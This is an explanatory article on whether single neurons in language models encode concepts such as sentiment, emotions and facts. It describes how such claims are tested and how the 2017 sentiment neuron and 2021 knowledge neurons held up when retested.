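# Claims that single neurons in language models encode concepts, and how they held up when retested

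## What single-neuron claims say and how they are tested

A language model is a computer program that takes the preceding words of a text and assigns a probability to every possible next word (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026, *Speech and Language Processing*). To produce these probabilities, it computes a very large number of intermediate values. A neuron is one of those values, and its activation is the size it takes on a given input. A single-unit claim is the claim that one neuron, or a very small set of neurons, carries a concept or behaviour that people have a name for. Since 2017 researchers have made such claims about sentiment, facts, skills, safety, truth and hallucination (when a model fluently makes up things that are false).

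Single-neuron claims have practical appeal. If one neuron's activation tracks whether a model is making something up, an operator can monitor it with almost no extra computation, and if changing that activation changes the behaviour, an engineer can repair one fault without retraining the whole model. The claims also have an analogy in neuroscience, where researchers have recorded single brain cells that respond to pictures of one particular person.

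Here, "neuron" means one cell of a recurrent layer in the 2017 model and one intermediate value of a feed-forward layer in the transformers that came later. Recurrent layers are an older design that processes text step by step and carries a running state forward. *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models* (Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi, 2021) uses the word more broadly, for any single dimension of the output of any part of a network.

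### The neuron inside a feed-forward layer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), represents each token as a list of numbers, called a vector, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. Attention layers move information between tokens. Feed-forward layers work on each token's vector separately, and they hold about two-thirds of the model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, write such a layer, leaving out some constants, as

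FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

where x is the token's vector and K and V are two matrices, that is, tables of learned numbers. The layer first multiplies x with each row of K, which gives one number per row, large when x points in much the same direction as the row. The function f then replaces every negative number with zero. What comes out for row i is the activation of neuron i. Finally the layer multiplies row i of V by that activation and adds up the results over all the rows. If x is (1, 2) and a row of K is (0.5, 1), the activation is 0.5 + 2 = 2.5, and the layer adds 2.5 times the matching row of V to its output. If the row of K is (1, −1), the product is −1, f turns it into 0, and the neuron contributes nothing.

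Geva and colleagues proposed viewing this arithmetic as a memory. Each row of K is a key that matches some pattern in the text so far, and the corresponding row of V is a value that makes certain next tokens more likely. In their illustration, one key matches text that describes a period of time and ends in "a", and its value makes the word "while" more likely.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" reports a test on a 16-layer language model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer. The researchers sampled ten neurons from every layer, collected the 25 text beginnings that activated each one most strongly, and had graduate students look for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. For one neuron in the fifth layer, nearly all the texts ended in the word "press",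 whether it meant pushing a button or the news media, and a few were about news media in general. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly shared last words, and shared topics were more common in the upper layers.

The evidence about values was weaker. Even in the upper layers, a value's top-ranked word matched the word that followed the neuron's strongest example only about 3.5% of the time, though this was far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. Single neurons also seldom determined a layer's prediction. A typical input activated between 10% and 50% of the neurons in a layer, so a claim about one neuron usually describes one of hundreds of terms in a sum. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked next word was not the top-ranked word of any of its neurons.

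Many newer models use gated feed-forward layers, which compute two numbers from x and multiply them to get each neuron's activation. Ye, Suzuki and colleagues (2025), in *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders*, apply the key-value view to these layers too, since the activation is still a single number that scales a single row of V. Even small models have many neurons. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, counted between 229,376 and 350,208 in models of two to four billion parameters.

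The formula also shows exactly what two common interventions do. Suppression sets a neuron's activation to zero, which removes its row of V from the sum. Amplification multiplies the activation, for example by three, which triples the row's contribution. The rest of the model then runs using the altered sum.

### Probes and the L1 penalty

Many searches for a concept neuron begin with a probe. Researchers run a trained language model on labelled texts, record its activations, and train a separate classifier to predict the labels from those activations, without changing the language model (Belinkov, 2021, *Probing Classifiers*).

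Logistic regression is a common classifier. It gives every neuron a weight w, computes the score s = b + w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … from the activations a and a constant b, and converts the score into a probability, 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ). A score of 0 means 50%, and a score of 2 means about 88%. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit the labels. When there are thousands of neurons, nearly all of them normally end up with nonzero weights, so the classifier doesn't help to find a single neuron.

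The L1 penalty leaves only a short list of neurons with nonzero weights. It adds λ(|w₁| + |w₂| + …) to the error that training minimises, where λ is a number the researcher chooses. Each unit of weight adds λ to the total, however small the weight already is. Training therefore sets a weight to exactly zero unless it reduces the error by more than the penalty it adds. The main alternative, the L2 penalty, uses the square of each weight. This makes the penalty on small weights close to zero, so they shrink without vanishing.

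The list is short partly because of the penalty. *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?* (Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues, 2018) combined the two penalties because L1 alone tends to keep one neuron from a correlated group and drop the others. A strong penalty also lowers accuracy. The paper's probe for English parts of speech was right 94.0% of the time without a penalty, 90.9% with an L1 penalty of λ = 0.0001, and 47.7% with λ = 0.01. If a probe keeps only one neuron, that neuron is informative, but the neurons it dropped may be too.

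### Five tests

Detection means that a neuron's activation predicts the concept. Researchers usually measure it by a probe's accuracy. That accuracy needs a baseline, because classifiers in studies Belinkov cites extracted a good deal of information even from networks with random parameters. He also stresses that a probe shows only correlation, so the model may never use the information the probe detects.

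A neuron influences a behaviour if changing its activation changes the behaviour. Showing that a neuron detects a concept does not establish this influence. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, ranked neurons in a multilingual model by several methods. They compared how well a probe performed using the top neurons with how much the model's predictions shifted when they altered those neurons. The neurons most useful to the probe overlapped with those that most affected the predictions, but the two sets were not the same. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use the example of a model refusing a harmful request. If activations in some layer predict refusal, a researcher may say that refusal is readable there. If changing them changes the refusal rate, the researcher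 may say that this intervention works under the conditions tried. Neither result justifies a claim to have found *the* refusal mechanism.

The conclusion can depend heavily on the choice of intervention. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a small model that was answering two-option questions about capital cities. Suppressing them cut the model's margin for the right answer by 27%, while suppressing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. But giving the same 12 neurons the activations they had on other capital questions also did almost nothing. Their activations barely varied from question to question, and suppression had removed a near-constant signal on which the answers depended. The neurons did affect the answers, but Yavuz found no sign that this effect had to do with any particular capital.

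Necessity is a stronger property: without the neuron, the behaviour is lost, or nobody can read the concept from the model any more. Li and Subramani measure a graded version of it for sets of neurons. They suppress the chosen set, suppress a random set of the same size for comparison, and compute

necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the chosen set) / accuracy of the untouched model.

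The random set is a control, since removing any part of a network may do some harm. *Sufficiency* means that the neurons can do the job without the others. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (2026) tests this by suppressing the other neurons in the same layers, except for a few that are always on. One example is a group of six neurons that makes the model write "an" before a vowel.

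A neuron can have a strong effect without being necessary, because other neurons can produce the same effect. In a second experiment, Yavuz used questions with an intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from the simpler question about the country changed the answer from "Paris" to "France". Yavuz then tried all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Across three small models, the full group switched the answer in 28 cases. In 17 of those, two subsets with no neurons in common could each switch it alone.

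Specificity means that changing the neuron does not affect unrelated behaviour. Researchers measure it in two easily confused ways. *CRANE* (2026), which looks for language-specific neurons, intervenes on one set of neurons and compares the effects across languages. It counts the set as specific to a language only if the intervention hurts that language disproportionately. Li and Subramani instead compare how suppressing different sets affects the same task. Their specificity gap is the accuracy lost on a task when they suppress its own set, minus the average accuracy lost on that task when they suppress other tasks' sets.

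A claim is stable if the same neurons turn up again when the wording, data, method or random seed (the random starting numbers of a training run) changes. Neurons can't be matched by number across seeds, because neuron 812 in one trained model has no special relation to neuron 812 in another. Dalvi and colleagues instead trained several models for the same task and looked for neurons whose activations correlated across them.

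Results on stability vary widely. Antverg and Belinkov found that the 100 top-ranked neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and in French had 70 in common, where chance would give 13. Li and Subramani selected the most important tenth of all neurons for each example of a task. Neurons that recurred in at least half of the examples made up a median of about 4% of that tenth. Yet suppressing these recurring neurons hurt performance on their own task far more than suppressing another task's set did, so a set of neurons can be specific to a task even when most of the important neurons change from example to example.

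### An invented neuron

Suppose a model answers customers' messages and its neuron 812 seems to encode "this message is a complaint". Researchers collect 100 complaints and 100 other messages. With no neuron suppressed, the model apologises in reply to 80 of the complaints and solves 80 of 100 arithmetic problems. Suppressing a random neuron changes neither figure.

| Test | What the researchers do | What they find | Outcome |
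|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | Label a message a complaint if the activation is above 1 | 180 of 200 labels are right | Pass |
| Influence | Suppress the neuron, then triple its activation | Apologies fall from 80 to 60, then rise to 95 | Pass |
| Necessity | Count the apologies left under suppression; train a probe on all the other neurons | 60 apologies remain; the probe gets 180 of 200 right | Fail |
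| Specificity | Suppress the neuron during the arithmetic problems | Right answers fall from 80 to 60 | Fail |
| Stability | Repeat the search on five new sets of complaints | Neuron 812 comes out on top once | Fail |

Li and Subramani's formula gives this neuron a necessity of (80 − 60)/80 = 0.25. That is far enough above zero that a paper could fairly report it as an effect, but three-quarters of the apologies remain without the neuron, and a probe detects complaints just as well. Removing the neuron also reduces arithmetic performance by as much as it reduces apologies. Neuron 812 may be polysemantic (responding to several unrelated things), and other neurons may carry the same information about complaints, in which case small differences between samples determine which neuron ranks highest.

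The first two results still hold. The neuron's activation predicts complaints, and changing it changes how often the model apologises. But calling it "the complaint neuron" would be inaccurate, because it is one of several neurons that make an apology more likely, and changing it also affects arithmetic.

### Rerunning, extending and reinterpreting

Later studies test single-neuron claims in different ways, and how to interpret a disagreement with the original depends on the type of study. A rerun repeats the original procedure on the same model and data. If its results differ, one of the studies contains an error, or the original result depended on a detail that the first paper left out.

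An extension applies the procedure to other models, languages or data, where a failure narrows the claim without making the first result wrong. Yavuz's study is an extension prompted by a demonstration from Goodfire, an interpretability company. Goodfire removed 18 neurons from the model Qwen3-32B, which changed its answer to a riddle about *The Lion King* from "Scar" to "Simba". Yavuz used smaller models and newly selected neurons, and explicitly does not claim to refute Goodfire's result.

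To reinterpret a claim is to accept its measurements but dispute what they mean. Earlier studies had used a probe to rank neurons, then judged the ranking by that same probe's accuracy on the top neurons. Antverg and Belinkov paired probes with different rankings. In some cases, one type of probe did better with a random or even reversed ranking than another type did with its own top-ranked neurons. The accuracies in the earlier papers could therefore all be correct and still depend as much on the probe as on the neurons.

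## The sentiment neuron (2017)

In April 2017, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever at OpenAI reported in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* that one unit in a language model tracked whether a product review was favourable. They wanted to know whether a model that learns only to predict text picks up features useful for other tasks, and had not set out to find such a unit. They chose sentiment as their main test.

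The model was a multiplicative LSTM, a type of recurrent network, with a single layer of 4,096 units. It processed text one byte at a time, which in English usually means one character. After each byte, it updated all its units and assigned a probability to every possible next byte. The training text was 82 million Amazon product reviews, about 38 billion bytes, with no sentiment labels. One pass through it took a month on four graphics processors.

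### How the unit came to light

To turn the model into a sentiment classifier, Radford and colleagues ran it over labelled texts, took the value of every unit after the last byte, and squeezed each value to between −1 and 1. They trained a logistic regression on these 4,096 numbers, with an L1 penalty because it worked better than L2 when labelled examples were scarce. On the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), which contains single sentences from film reviews, the classifier was right 91.8% of the time. The previous record, set by an ensemble of 30 models, was 90.2%.

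The L1 penalty also led the researchers to the unit. According to OpenAI's announcement, *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* (2017), they noticed that the classifier relied on surprisingly few units, then found that one of them predicted sentiment very well by itself. Such a unit would help explain why the classifier needed only 11 labelled examples to match an earlier network trained on 6,920.

The researchers next examined the unit on IMDB film reviews, which are much longer than the SST sentences. The distribution of its final values had two distinct humps, one for negative reviews and one for positive ones. A cut-off between the humps classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for a classifier using all 4,096 units. From this gap of 0.58 percentage points, Radford and colleagues inferred that this one unit held almost all the information about sentiment that the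 model retained.

The comparison does not justify that inference, because the other 4,095 units may contain the same information. The 2017 paper does not report a classifier trained without the sentiment neuron.

To test whether the unit influenced the model's output, Radford and colleagues held it at +1 or −1 at every step while the model generated new reviews. With the unit at +1, the model generated praise for hammocks and well-fitting trousers. With the unit at −1, it generated complaints, including one that called a blank package "a waste of time and money". Some of the negative reviews also contained praise, such as one that opened with "Great little item" before describing how hard it was to attach to a crib. The researchers suggested that the training data might explain this, since it contained more than five times as many five-star reviews as one-star reviews.

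OpenAI called the unit a "direct dial" for sentiment. *Generating Sentiment-Preserving Fake Online Reviews Using Neural Language Models* (2019) later described setting it to +1 or −1 to give machine-written reviews a chosen sentiment. The evidence for this control in the 2017 paper is a page of randomly drawn samples. They make it plausible that the unit influences sentiment, but the paper doesn't measure how often the sentiment came out as intended or what else changed in the text.

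Radford and colleagues called it an open question why the model had learned such a clean feature. They suggested that sentiment might be very useful for predicting the next byte of a review. Another possibility they raised was that the gates of an LSTM, which control what each unit keeps and forgets, may encourage the network to align a concept with a single unit because they act on every unit separately. They also expected the result to depend on the training text, and doubted that a model trained on novels would represent the sentiment of a review as exactly. OpenAI went further in its announcement, saying it believed the phenomenon was a general property of certain large networks trained to predict the next step of their input.

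### Retraining the model and deleting the unit

Puri, Kirby and colleagues at NVIDIA repeated the training in *Large Scale Language Modeling* (2018), mainly to make it faster. They cut the training time from a month to four hours by using 128 processors. In slower runs on eight processors, their 4,096-unit models reached 90.2% to 91.5% on SST and 91.7% to 92.5% on IMDB, close to the original. The classifiers used all the units, so these accuracies confirm that the model as a whole is good at sentiment but don't test the claim about one unit.

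Donnelly and Roegiest tested the unit itself in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations* (2019). They first trained the model again from scratch, and again one unit stood out for its weight in the classifier. Its sign was reversed, so high values now meant negative sentiment, and they report the same reversal in NVIDIA's version. The sign is arbitrary because flipping both the weights that write to a unit and the weights that read from it leaves the network's output unchanged. A strong sentiment unit is therefore a repeatable product of this architecture and training text.

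For the deletion experiment, Donnelly and Roegiest used the trained model OpenAI had released. They trained classifiers on all 4,096 units, on the sentiment neuron alone, and on the other 4,095 units. Besides SST and IMDB, they used two sets of short texts, one of film reviews (MR) and one of customer reviews (CR).

| Inputs to the classifier | SST | MR | CR | IMDB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 4,096 units | 91.76% | 87.52% | 91.38% | 92.28% |
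| All except the sentiment neuron | 91.87% | 86.96% | 90.72% | 91.77% |
| The sentiment neuron alone | 88.52% | 84.52% | 88.33% | 91.46% |

Deleting the unit lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 points, so the other units contain enough information about sentiment for a classifier to do almost exactly as well without it. On SST, accuracy rose by 0.11 points, or roughly two sentences in a test set of about 2,000. This is weak evidence for Donnelly and Roegiest's view that the unit can interfere with classification.

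Radford and colleagues reported the unit's own accuracy only for IMDB, the dataset in the table where the unit comes closest to the full set. On the three collections of short texts, it falls about three points behind. On SST, its error rate is 11.48%, compared with 8.24% for the full set, or about 39% more mistakes.

Donnelly and Roegiest then drew 1,000 random sets of 100 units and trained a classifier on each. Most of these classifiers beat the sentiment neuron, whose score fell in the lower tail of their distribution. The neuron's presence in some of the sets can't explain this, because each set had only a 2.4% chance of containing it. They concluded that a meaningful amount of sentiment information lies outside the neuron.

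That conclusion is right, but comparing 100 units with one favors the 100, because a classifier can combine many weak signals into a strong one. If 100 units each predicted the label correctly only 56% of the time and made independent mistakes, a majority vote among them would be right about 89% of the time, roughly the sentiment neuron's accuracy on SST. Real units make overlapping mistakes, so each would have to be somewhat more accurate than 56%. Still, a random set can outperform the sentiment neuron even if none of its units strongly predicts sentiment on its own. The experiment shows that the information is widely spread, but it doesn't contradict the finding that this one unit is a remarkably good predictor.

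Donnelly and Roegiest also made a fairer comparison, between single units, by training a separate classifier on each unit for SST and IMDB. Most units predicted sentiment poorly, but a few rivalled the sentiment neuron. This challenges the original account more than the results for the random sets do, because it suggests that the sentiment neuron was not unique even as a single strong predictor.

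Their last experiment exposed a weakness in how both groups had read the model. Adding the word "Wonderful" to the end of every SST test sentence cut the accuracy of the classifier with all units from 91.76% to 52.17%, barely better than guessing. Adding "Terrible" instead cut it to 72.16%. On IMDB reviews, which are about ten times longer, adding one positive word made little difference, but adding ten cut accuracy to 50.30%.

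This classifier used the final values of all 4,096 units, so its failure can't be attributed to the sentiment neuron alone. It failed because a final value mostly reflects what the network has just read. When Donnelly and Roegiest averaged each unit over the whole text instead, the classifier still scored 89.13% on SST with "Wonderful" added. On unaltered SST sentences, however, it scored 88.03% with averages and 91.76% with final values. Averaging also spread the classifier's weight over more units, so how much a single unit stands out depends partly on whether researchers use final values or averages.

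The claim that the unit detects sentiment held up easily in these tests. Neither later study produced evidence against the claim that it influences the model's output. However, the unit is not necessary for reading sentiment from the model, which anyone can do without it. These results don't show whether the model needs the unit to write consistently favourable or unfavourable reviews. Radford and colleagues forced the unit to extreme values, while Donnelly and Roegiest removed it only from the classifier's inputs. Neither paper reports suppressing it inside the running model.

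### From one unit to a direction

In transformers, the best-supported successor to the sentiment neuron is a direction, a weighted combination of many activations that researchers treat as one unit of meaning. A single neuron is the special case where one weight is 1 and the rest are 0, which is why *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) cites the 2017 neuron as a precursor.

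Tigges and colleagues looked for a sentiment direction in the residual stream, the vector for each token to which every layer adds its output. They filled the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it" with either positive or negative words and recorded the vectors at the adjective. The simplest way to get a direction is to subtract the average vector of the negative sentences from the average vector of the positive ones. They also tried four other methods, including using the weights of a logistic regression. In the smallest GPT-2 model, the five directions had cosine similarities between 73% and 99%, where 100% means identical and 0% means unrelated. Their similarity to a random direction never exceeded 2.4%.

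None of these directions was concentrated on a few coordinates. Tigges and colleagues had expected this because the arithmetic of the residual stream, unlike the unit-by-unit gates of an LSTM, gives individual coordinates no special role. But their result does not rule out a sentiment neuron in a feed-forward layer, because they focused on attention layers and left individual neurons largely to future work.

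The sentiment direction has passed a test that nobody in these studies ran on the 2017 unit. In *Language Models Linearly Represent Sentiment*, the published version of the study, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2024) tested a model with 2.8 billion parameters on SST sentences it had classified correctly. They removed the sentiment direction from every token in every layer as the model ran, by replacing the component along it with its average. Accuracy fell from 100% to 62%, compared with 50% for guessing. On IMDB reviews, the same kind of removal reduced accuracy to 57%. Removing random directions changed accuracy by less than one point, but this is a weak control because a random direction in a space of thousands of dimensions contains very little of anything the model uses.

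The direction's measured effect depends on the method used to find it. In another experiment, Tigges and colleagues paired positive and negative phrases from SST and swapped only their activations' components along the direction, in a single layer of a smaller model. This reversed the model's prediction in 53.5% of cases with the best method, 16.8% with logistic regression and 0.6% with a random direction. But the best method optimises the direction for the effect of such swaps on the training sentences, and the researchers warned in the 2023 version that it might overfit. They also suspected that the direction could be split into several more specific kinds of sentiment.

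When Tigges and colleagues removed the sentiment direction only at commas, accuracy on SST still fell to 82%, so the model had stored some of its sentiment summary on punctuation. OpenAI had seen something similar in its 2017 model. In a review that complained about what "got lost in the film", the sentiment neuron's activation shifted after "lost" and shifted further at the end of the sentence, although the words in between had no sentiment.

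### The search for emotion neurons

In *Do Large Language Models Have “Emotion Neurons”?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) explicitly extended the sentiment-neuron idea to anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise in two Llama 3.1 models. For each feed-forward neuron, they measured how often it was active on text expressing each emotion, converted the six frequencies into shares p that add up to 1, and computed the entropy −Σ p log p. Entropy is zero for a neuron active for only one emotion and highest for one equally active for all six. They kept the 1% of neurons with the lowest entropy.

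In the 8-billion-parameter model, this left between 1,070 neurons (for surprise) and 1,882 (for anger). Suppressing them had inconsistent effects. Accuracy at recognising disgust fell from 96.11% to 37.22% without the disgust neurons. Suppressing the happiness neurons had almost no effect on recognising happiness, and suppressing the anger neurons slightly *improved* the recognition of anger. In the 70-billion-parameter model, suppressing the disgust neurons had no noticeable effect on recognising disgust. Lee and colleagues proposed that other neurons compensate for the suppressed ones, and warned against concluding that such emotions have no neurons. They may be right, but by this reasoning a fall in accuracy is evidence for emotion neurons, while the lack of one isn't evidence against them.

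Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are Emotion and Rhetoric Neurons in LLM?*, had the same difficulty. When they suppressed neurons chosen by a similar entropy criterion, accuracy rose for five of the six emotions, by as much as 7.92 points for anger. They then devised an adaptive procedure that instead selects neurons by how much their average activation differs between target and other sentences, and weakens them without necessarily setting them to zero. If accuracy on a development set doesn't drop, the procedure strengthens the intervention. On separate test data, accuracy then fell by 7.85 to 14.26 points, depending on the emotion.

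The separate test data protect against one kind of error, but the procedure searches for an intervention that does damage, so one should expect damage. A useful control would run the same search on random neurons. Zheng and colleagues report no such control, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall is due to emotion neurons.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, criticised the erratic results of Lee's team and started from directions instead. They instructed a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to reply with a given emotion, extracted a direction for that emotion in each layer, and ranked neurons by how strongly they pushed the residual stream along it. They calculated this push by multiplying a neuron's activation by the extent to which its row of V points in that direction. On a fresh test set, suppressing the top two to four neurons per layer sharply weakened the emotion's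 direction, and suppressing more, up to 128 per layer, had little further effect. Suppressing random sets of the same size had almost no effect when averaged over ten draws.

Random neurons were bound to do worse in this control, because the researchers chose the other neurons for pushing the model's state along a direction and then measured success by how far the state moved along that same direction. The generated text is better evidence. Wang and colleagues assembled about 560 components per emotion, including neurons and attention heads (the parallel parts of an attention layer), and added emotion-specific activations to them without giving the model any instruction about emotion. Another language model judged that 99.65% of the replies had the intended emotional style, compared with 91.22% when the researchers added the direction itself.

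In *Lost in Activations*, Singh, De Clercq and Lefever (2026) looked for emotion neurons in a multilingual model that had learned emotion labels from English text, and compared its activations in Arabic, Dutch, Japanese and Slovenian. Sensitivity to joy was spread over many neurons, while sensitivity to sadness was concentrated in a few. They did not test the effect of suppressing neurons, but name this as a next step. The model was a weak emotion classifier, with average F1 scores (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1) between 0.35 and 0.44 in the four languages.

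The most careful controls come from research on speech. In *Discovering and Causally Validating Emotion-Sensitive Neurons in Large Audio-Language Models*, Zhao, Schuller and Sisman (2026) studied three models that take spoken input. They compared several ways of selecting neurons, suppressed 0.5% of all neurons for each emotion, and tested the models on recordings not used for selection. They measured how suppressing each set affected its own emotion and the others, and used the average effect of five random sets of the same size as a baseline. They also shuffled the answer options so that a model's preference for a particular option number could not be mistaken for an effect on emotion.

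Suppressing the neurons chosen by the two best selection methods lowered recognition of the matching emotion by about 12 to 15 points. The average change for other emotions stayed within two points, and suppressing random sets changed accuracy by about half a point or less. The entropy criterion did much worse. In two of the three models, suppressing the neurons it selected changed accuracy on their own emotion by only about one point. The erratic results in text models may therefore come partly from poor neuron selection, although speech models could also differ from text models. Even the successful sets each contained well over a thousand neurons. When Zhao and colleagues selected neurons on one collection of recordings and suppressed them on another, the effects transferred only partly, and least reliably for neutral speech.

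## Knowledge neurons (2021)

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) proposed that a transformer expresses each fact through a handful of feed-forward neurons, which they called knowledge neurons. Facts seem less likely than sentiment to have their own neurons, because there are far more of them and each matters in only a few sentences, while a model that predicts reviews can use sentiment on nearly every line. Dai and colleagues started from the key-value view of feed-forward layers and hypothesised that the memories in these layers include facts. If they were right, an engineer could correct or delete a fact by changing a few rows of the value matrix V.

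Dai and colleagues studied a version of BERT with 12 layers and 3,072 feed-forward neurons per layer, or 36,864 in all. BERT fills in a blank using the words on both sides of it. A fact has a subject, a relation and an answer, such as Ireland, capital and Dublin, and BERT counts as knowing it if it completes "The capital of Ireland is __" with "Dublin". The study used 27,738 facts from ParaRel, which experts built to test whether models answer reworded questions consistently. The facts covered 34 relations, with an average of 8.63 wordings each.

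### From one blank to a handful of neurons

The search scores every neuron at the position of the blank, for one wording at a time. Let P(a) be the probability of "Dublin" when a neuron's activation is a, and let ā be the activation that BERT actually computes. The neuron's score is

Attr = ā ∫₀¹ P′(αā) dα

where P′ is the gradient, the rate at which the probability rises as the activation increases. This method, integrated gradients, moves the activation from zero to its actual value and adds up the gradient along the way. The gradient at ā alone could mislead. Once a neuron has pushed the probability of "Dublin" close to its ceiling, a little more activation changes almost nothing, so the gradient is near zero even if the answer depends on the neuron.

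Since the exact integral is impractical to compute, Dai and colleagues approximated it in 20 steps:

Attr ≈ (ā/20) · [P′(ā/20) + P′(2ā/20) + … + P′(ā)]

If the activation is 3 and the gradient is 0.04 at every step, the 20 gradients add up to 0.8, and multiplying by 3/20 gives a score of 0.12. The probability of "Dublin" is then 12 percentage points higher with the neuron at its usual activation than at zero. In general, when only one neuron changes, the exact integral equals P(ā) − P(0), the probability lost by suppressing that neuron. The search therefore selects neurons that influence the model's answer, whereas a probe selects neurons that detect a concept.

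For each wording, the researchers kept the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the top score. If the top score was 0.12, for example, they kept every neuron that scored above 0.024. Some of these neurons may help with grammar or with choosing a particular word, and have nothing to do with the fact. To remove them, Dai and colleagues compared wordings, reasoning that if the wordings were diverse enough, neurons for the fact should recur across them and the others should not. They began by keeping neurons that passed this threshold in more than 70% of the wordings, or at least seven out of nine.

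They then raised or lowered this percentage in steps of five points, separately for each relation, until the average number of neurons per fact was between two and five. The overall average was 4.13. Because the researchers chose the range in advance, this number doesn't measure how many neurons BERT uses for a fact. A target of 20 to 50 would have produced larger sets.

Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024) repeated the search on BERT in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* With the filter fixed at 70%, the average number of neurons per fact ranged from 0.17 for one relation to 29 for another. Bringing every relation into the range of two to five required filters from about 52% to 96%. Adjusting the filter therefore hides the fact that hardly any neurons recur in most wordings for some relations, while more than two dozen do for others.

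### Effects on BERT's answers

When Dai and colleagues suppressed a fact's knowledge neurons, the probability of the right answer fell by 29.03% on average. When they doubled the neurons' activations, it rose by 31.17%. For comparison, they repeated the selection but scored each neuron by its activation. Suppressing the neurons chosen this way lowered the probability by 1.47%, and doubling their activations also lowered it, by 1.27%.

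The comparison shows that a strongly active neuron is often unimportant for the answer, but it is an easy test for the knowledge neurons to pass. They were selected because they raised the probability of the right answer on ParaRel sentences, and the suppression experiment measured the same probability on ParaRel facts, so a large effect was almost guaranteed.

The percentages are also relative. If BERT gives "Dublin" a probability of 0.60 and its closest rival, "Belfast", 0.15, a fall of 29.03% takes "Dublin" to 0.60 × 0.7097 = 0.43. Even if "Belfast" gained everything that "Dublin" lost, it would reach only 0.32, and BERT would still answer "Dublin". The answer changes only if the two probabilities were already close. If they were 0.30 and 0.25, the same relative fall would take "Dublin" to 0.21, and BERT would answer "Belfast" even if the probability of "Belfast" hadn't risen. BERT could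 therefore still answer nearly every question correctly after an average fall of 29%.

Two facts with the same relation shared an average of 1.23 knowledge neurons, while two facts with different relations shared 0.09. For neurons chosen by activation instead of attribution, the overlaps were 2.85 and 1.92. Attribution therefore separates one relation from another, but roughly a quarter to a third of a fact's neurons were also selected for another fact with the same relation.

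For Ireland and Dublin, the search found two neurons, number 2141 in layer 9 and number 1122 in layer 10. Dai and colleagues collected web texts that mention both places and measured the neurons' average activation on each. The two highest values, 6.36 and 5.77, came from sentences calling Dublin the capital and largest city of Ireland. A sentence describing Dublin as the country's most iconic destination reached only 1.27. This is good evidence that the neurons respond to the capital relation. But every text in the comparison was about Ireland and Dublin, so neurons that respond to any statement about a capital would show the same pattern.

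In a larger comparison across all facts, the knowledge neurons had an average activation of 0.485 on web texts that contained both the subject and the answer, and 0.019 on texts chosen only for the subject. The researchers blanked out the answer in the first group and a random word in the second. This leaves a similar doubt, because a neuron that is active wherever a city's name belongs could produce the difference without carrying any particular fact. Yavuz's later experiment used different models, but it shows that this is a real possibility. In it, 12 influential neurons had almost the same activations whichever capital the question was about.

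In one of two case studies on practical uses, Dai and colleagues tried to replace the model's answer for a fact with a different one. They took the fact's knowledge neurons, dropped those shared by 10% or more of the facts with the same relation, and edited the rows of V for the rest. They subtracted the old answer's word vector from each row and added eight times the new answer's. The old answer stopped being the model's top prediction in 48.5% of cases, and the new answer became the top prediction in 34.4%. When they edited random neurons the same way, the rates were 4.7% and 0%.

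Erasing a whole relation worked better. The researchers set to zero the rows of the 20 neurons that recurred most often among its facts, then measured perplexity, which rises as the model gives the correct words less probability. For places of birth, perplexity rose by 106.6%, compared with 1.1% for other relations. The weakest of the four results was for citizenship, where perplexity rose by 36.7%, compared with 4.2% for other relations. These are some of the paper's best results on specificity, but they are for relations, which are much broader than single facts.

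### Two neurons for grammatical number

Niu and colleagues applied the search to grammar to test whether it finds anything specific to facts. In "Carl cures those horses", for example, the plural noun requires "those" instead of "that". They took 1,000 sentence pairs of this kind from BLiMP, a collection of minimally different sentence pairs in which only one sentence of each pair is grammatical. Then they searched BERT for the neurons behind the right choice among "this", "that", "these" and "those".

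The search found the same layer 9 neuron for every combination of a noun with "these" or "those", and the same layer 10 neuron for most combinations with "this" or "that". It found neither neuron for the opposite grammatical number. Suppressing the plural neuron lowered the probability of "these" and "those", and also of plural words not used in the search, such as "two", "both" and "several". Most singular words became more likely. No one had shown such wide generalisation for the Ireland neurons.

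But suppressing the neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which occurs more often with plurals but is also grammatical before a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting". Niu and colleagues concluded that the neuron tracks which words tend to appear together, and that this only resembles a grammatical rule. The singular neuron had a weaker effect, and "single", "unique" and "sole" did not follow its general pattern.

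Suppressing the number neurons changed few of BERT's choices. BERT preferred the grammatical word in 100% of the pairs before suppression and 94.8% afterwards. In the other three sets of sentences, which included irregular nouns and added adjectives, accuracy fell by only 2.0 to 2.7 points. The number neurons influence the choice but are seldom necessary for it. As in the Dublin and Belfast example, suppression can narrow the margin between two words without changing which one BERT prefers. BERT was very good at this task, so many of the margins were probably wide.

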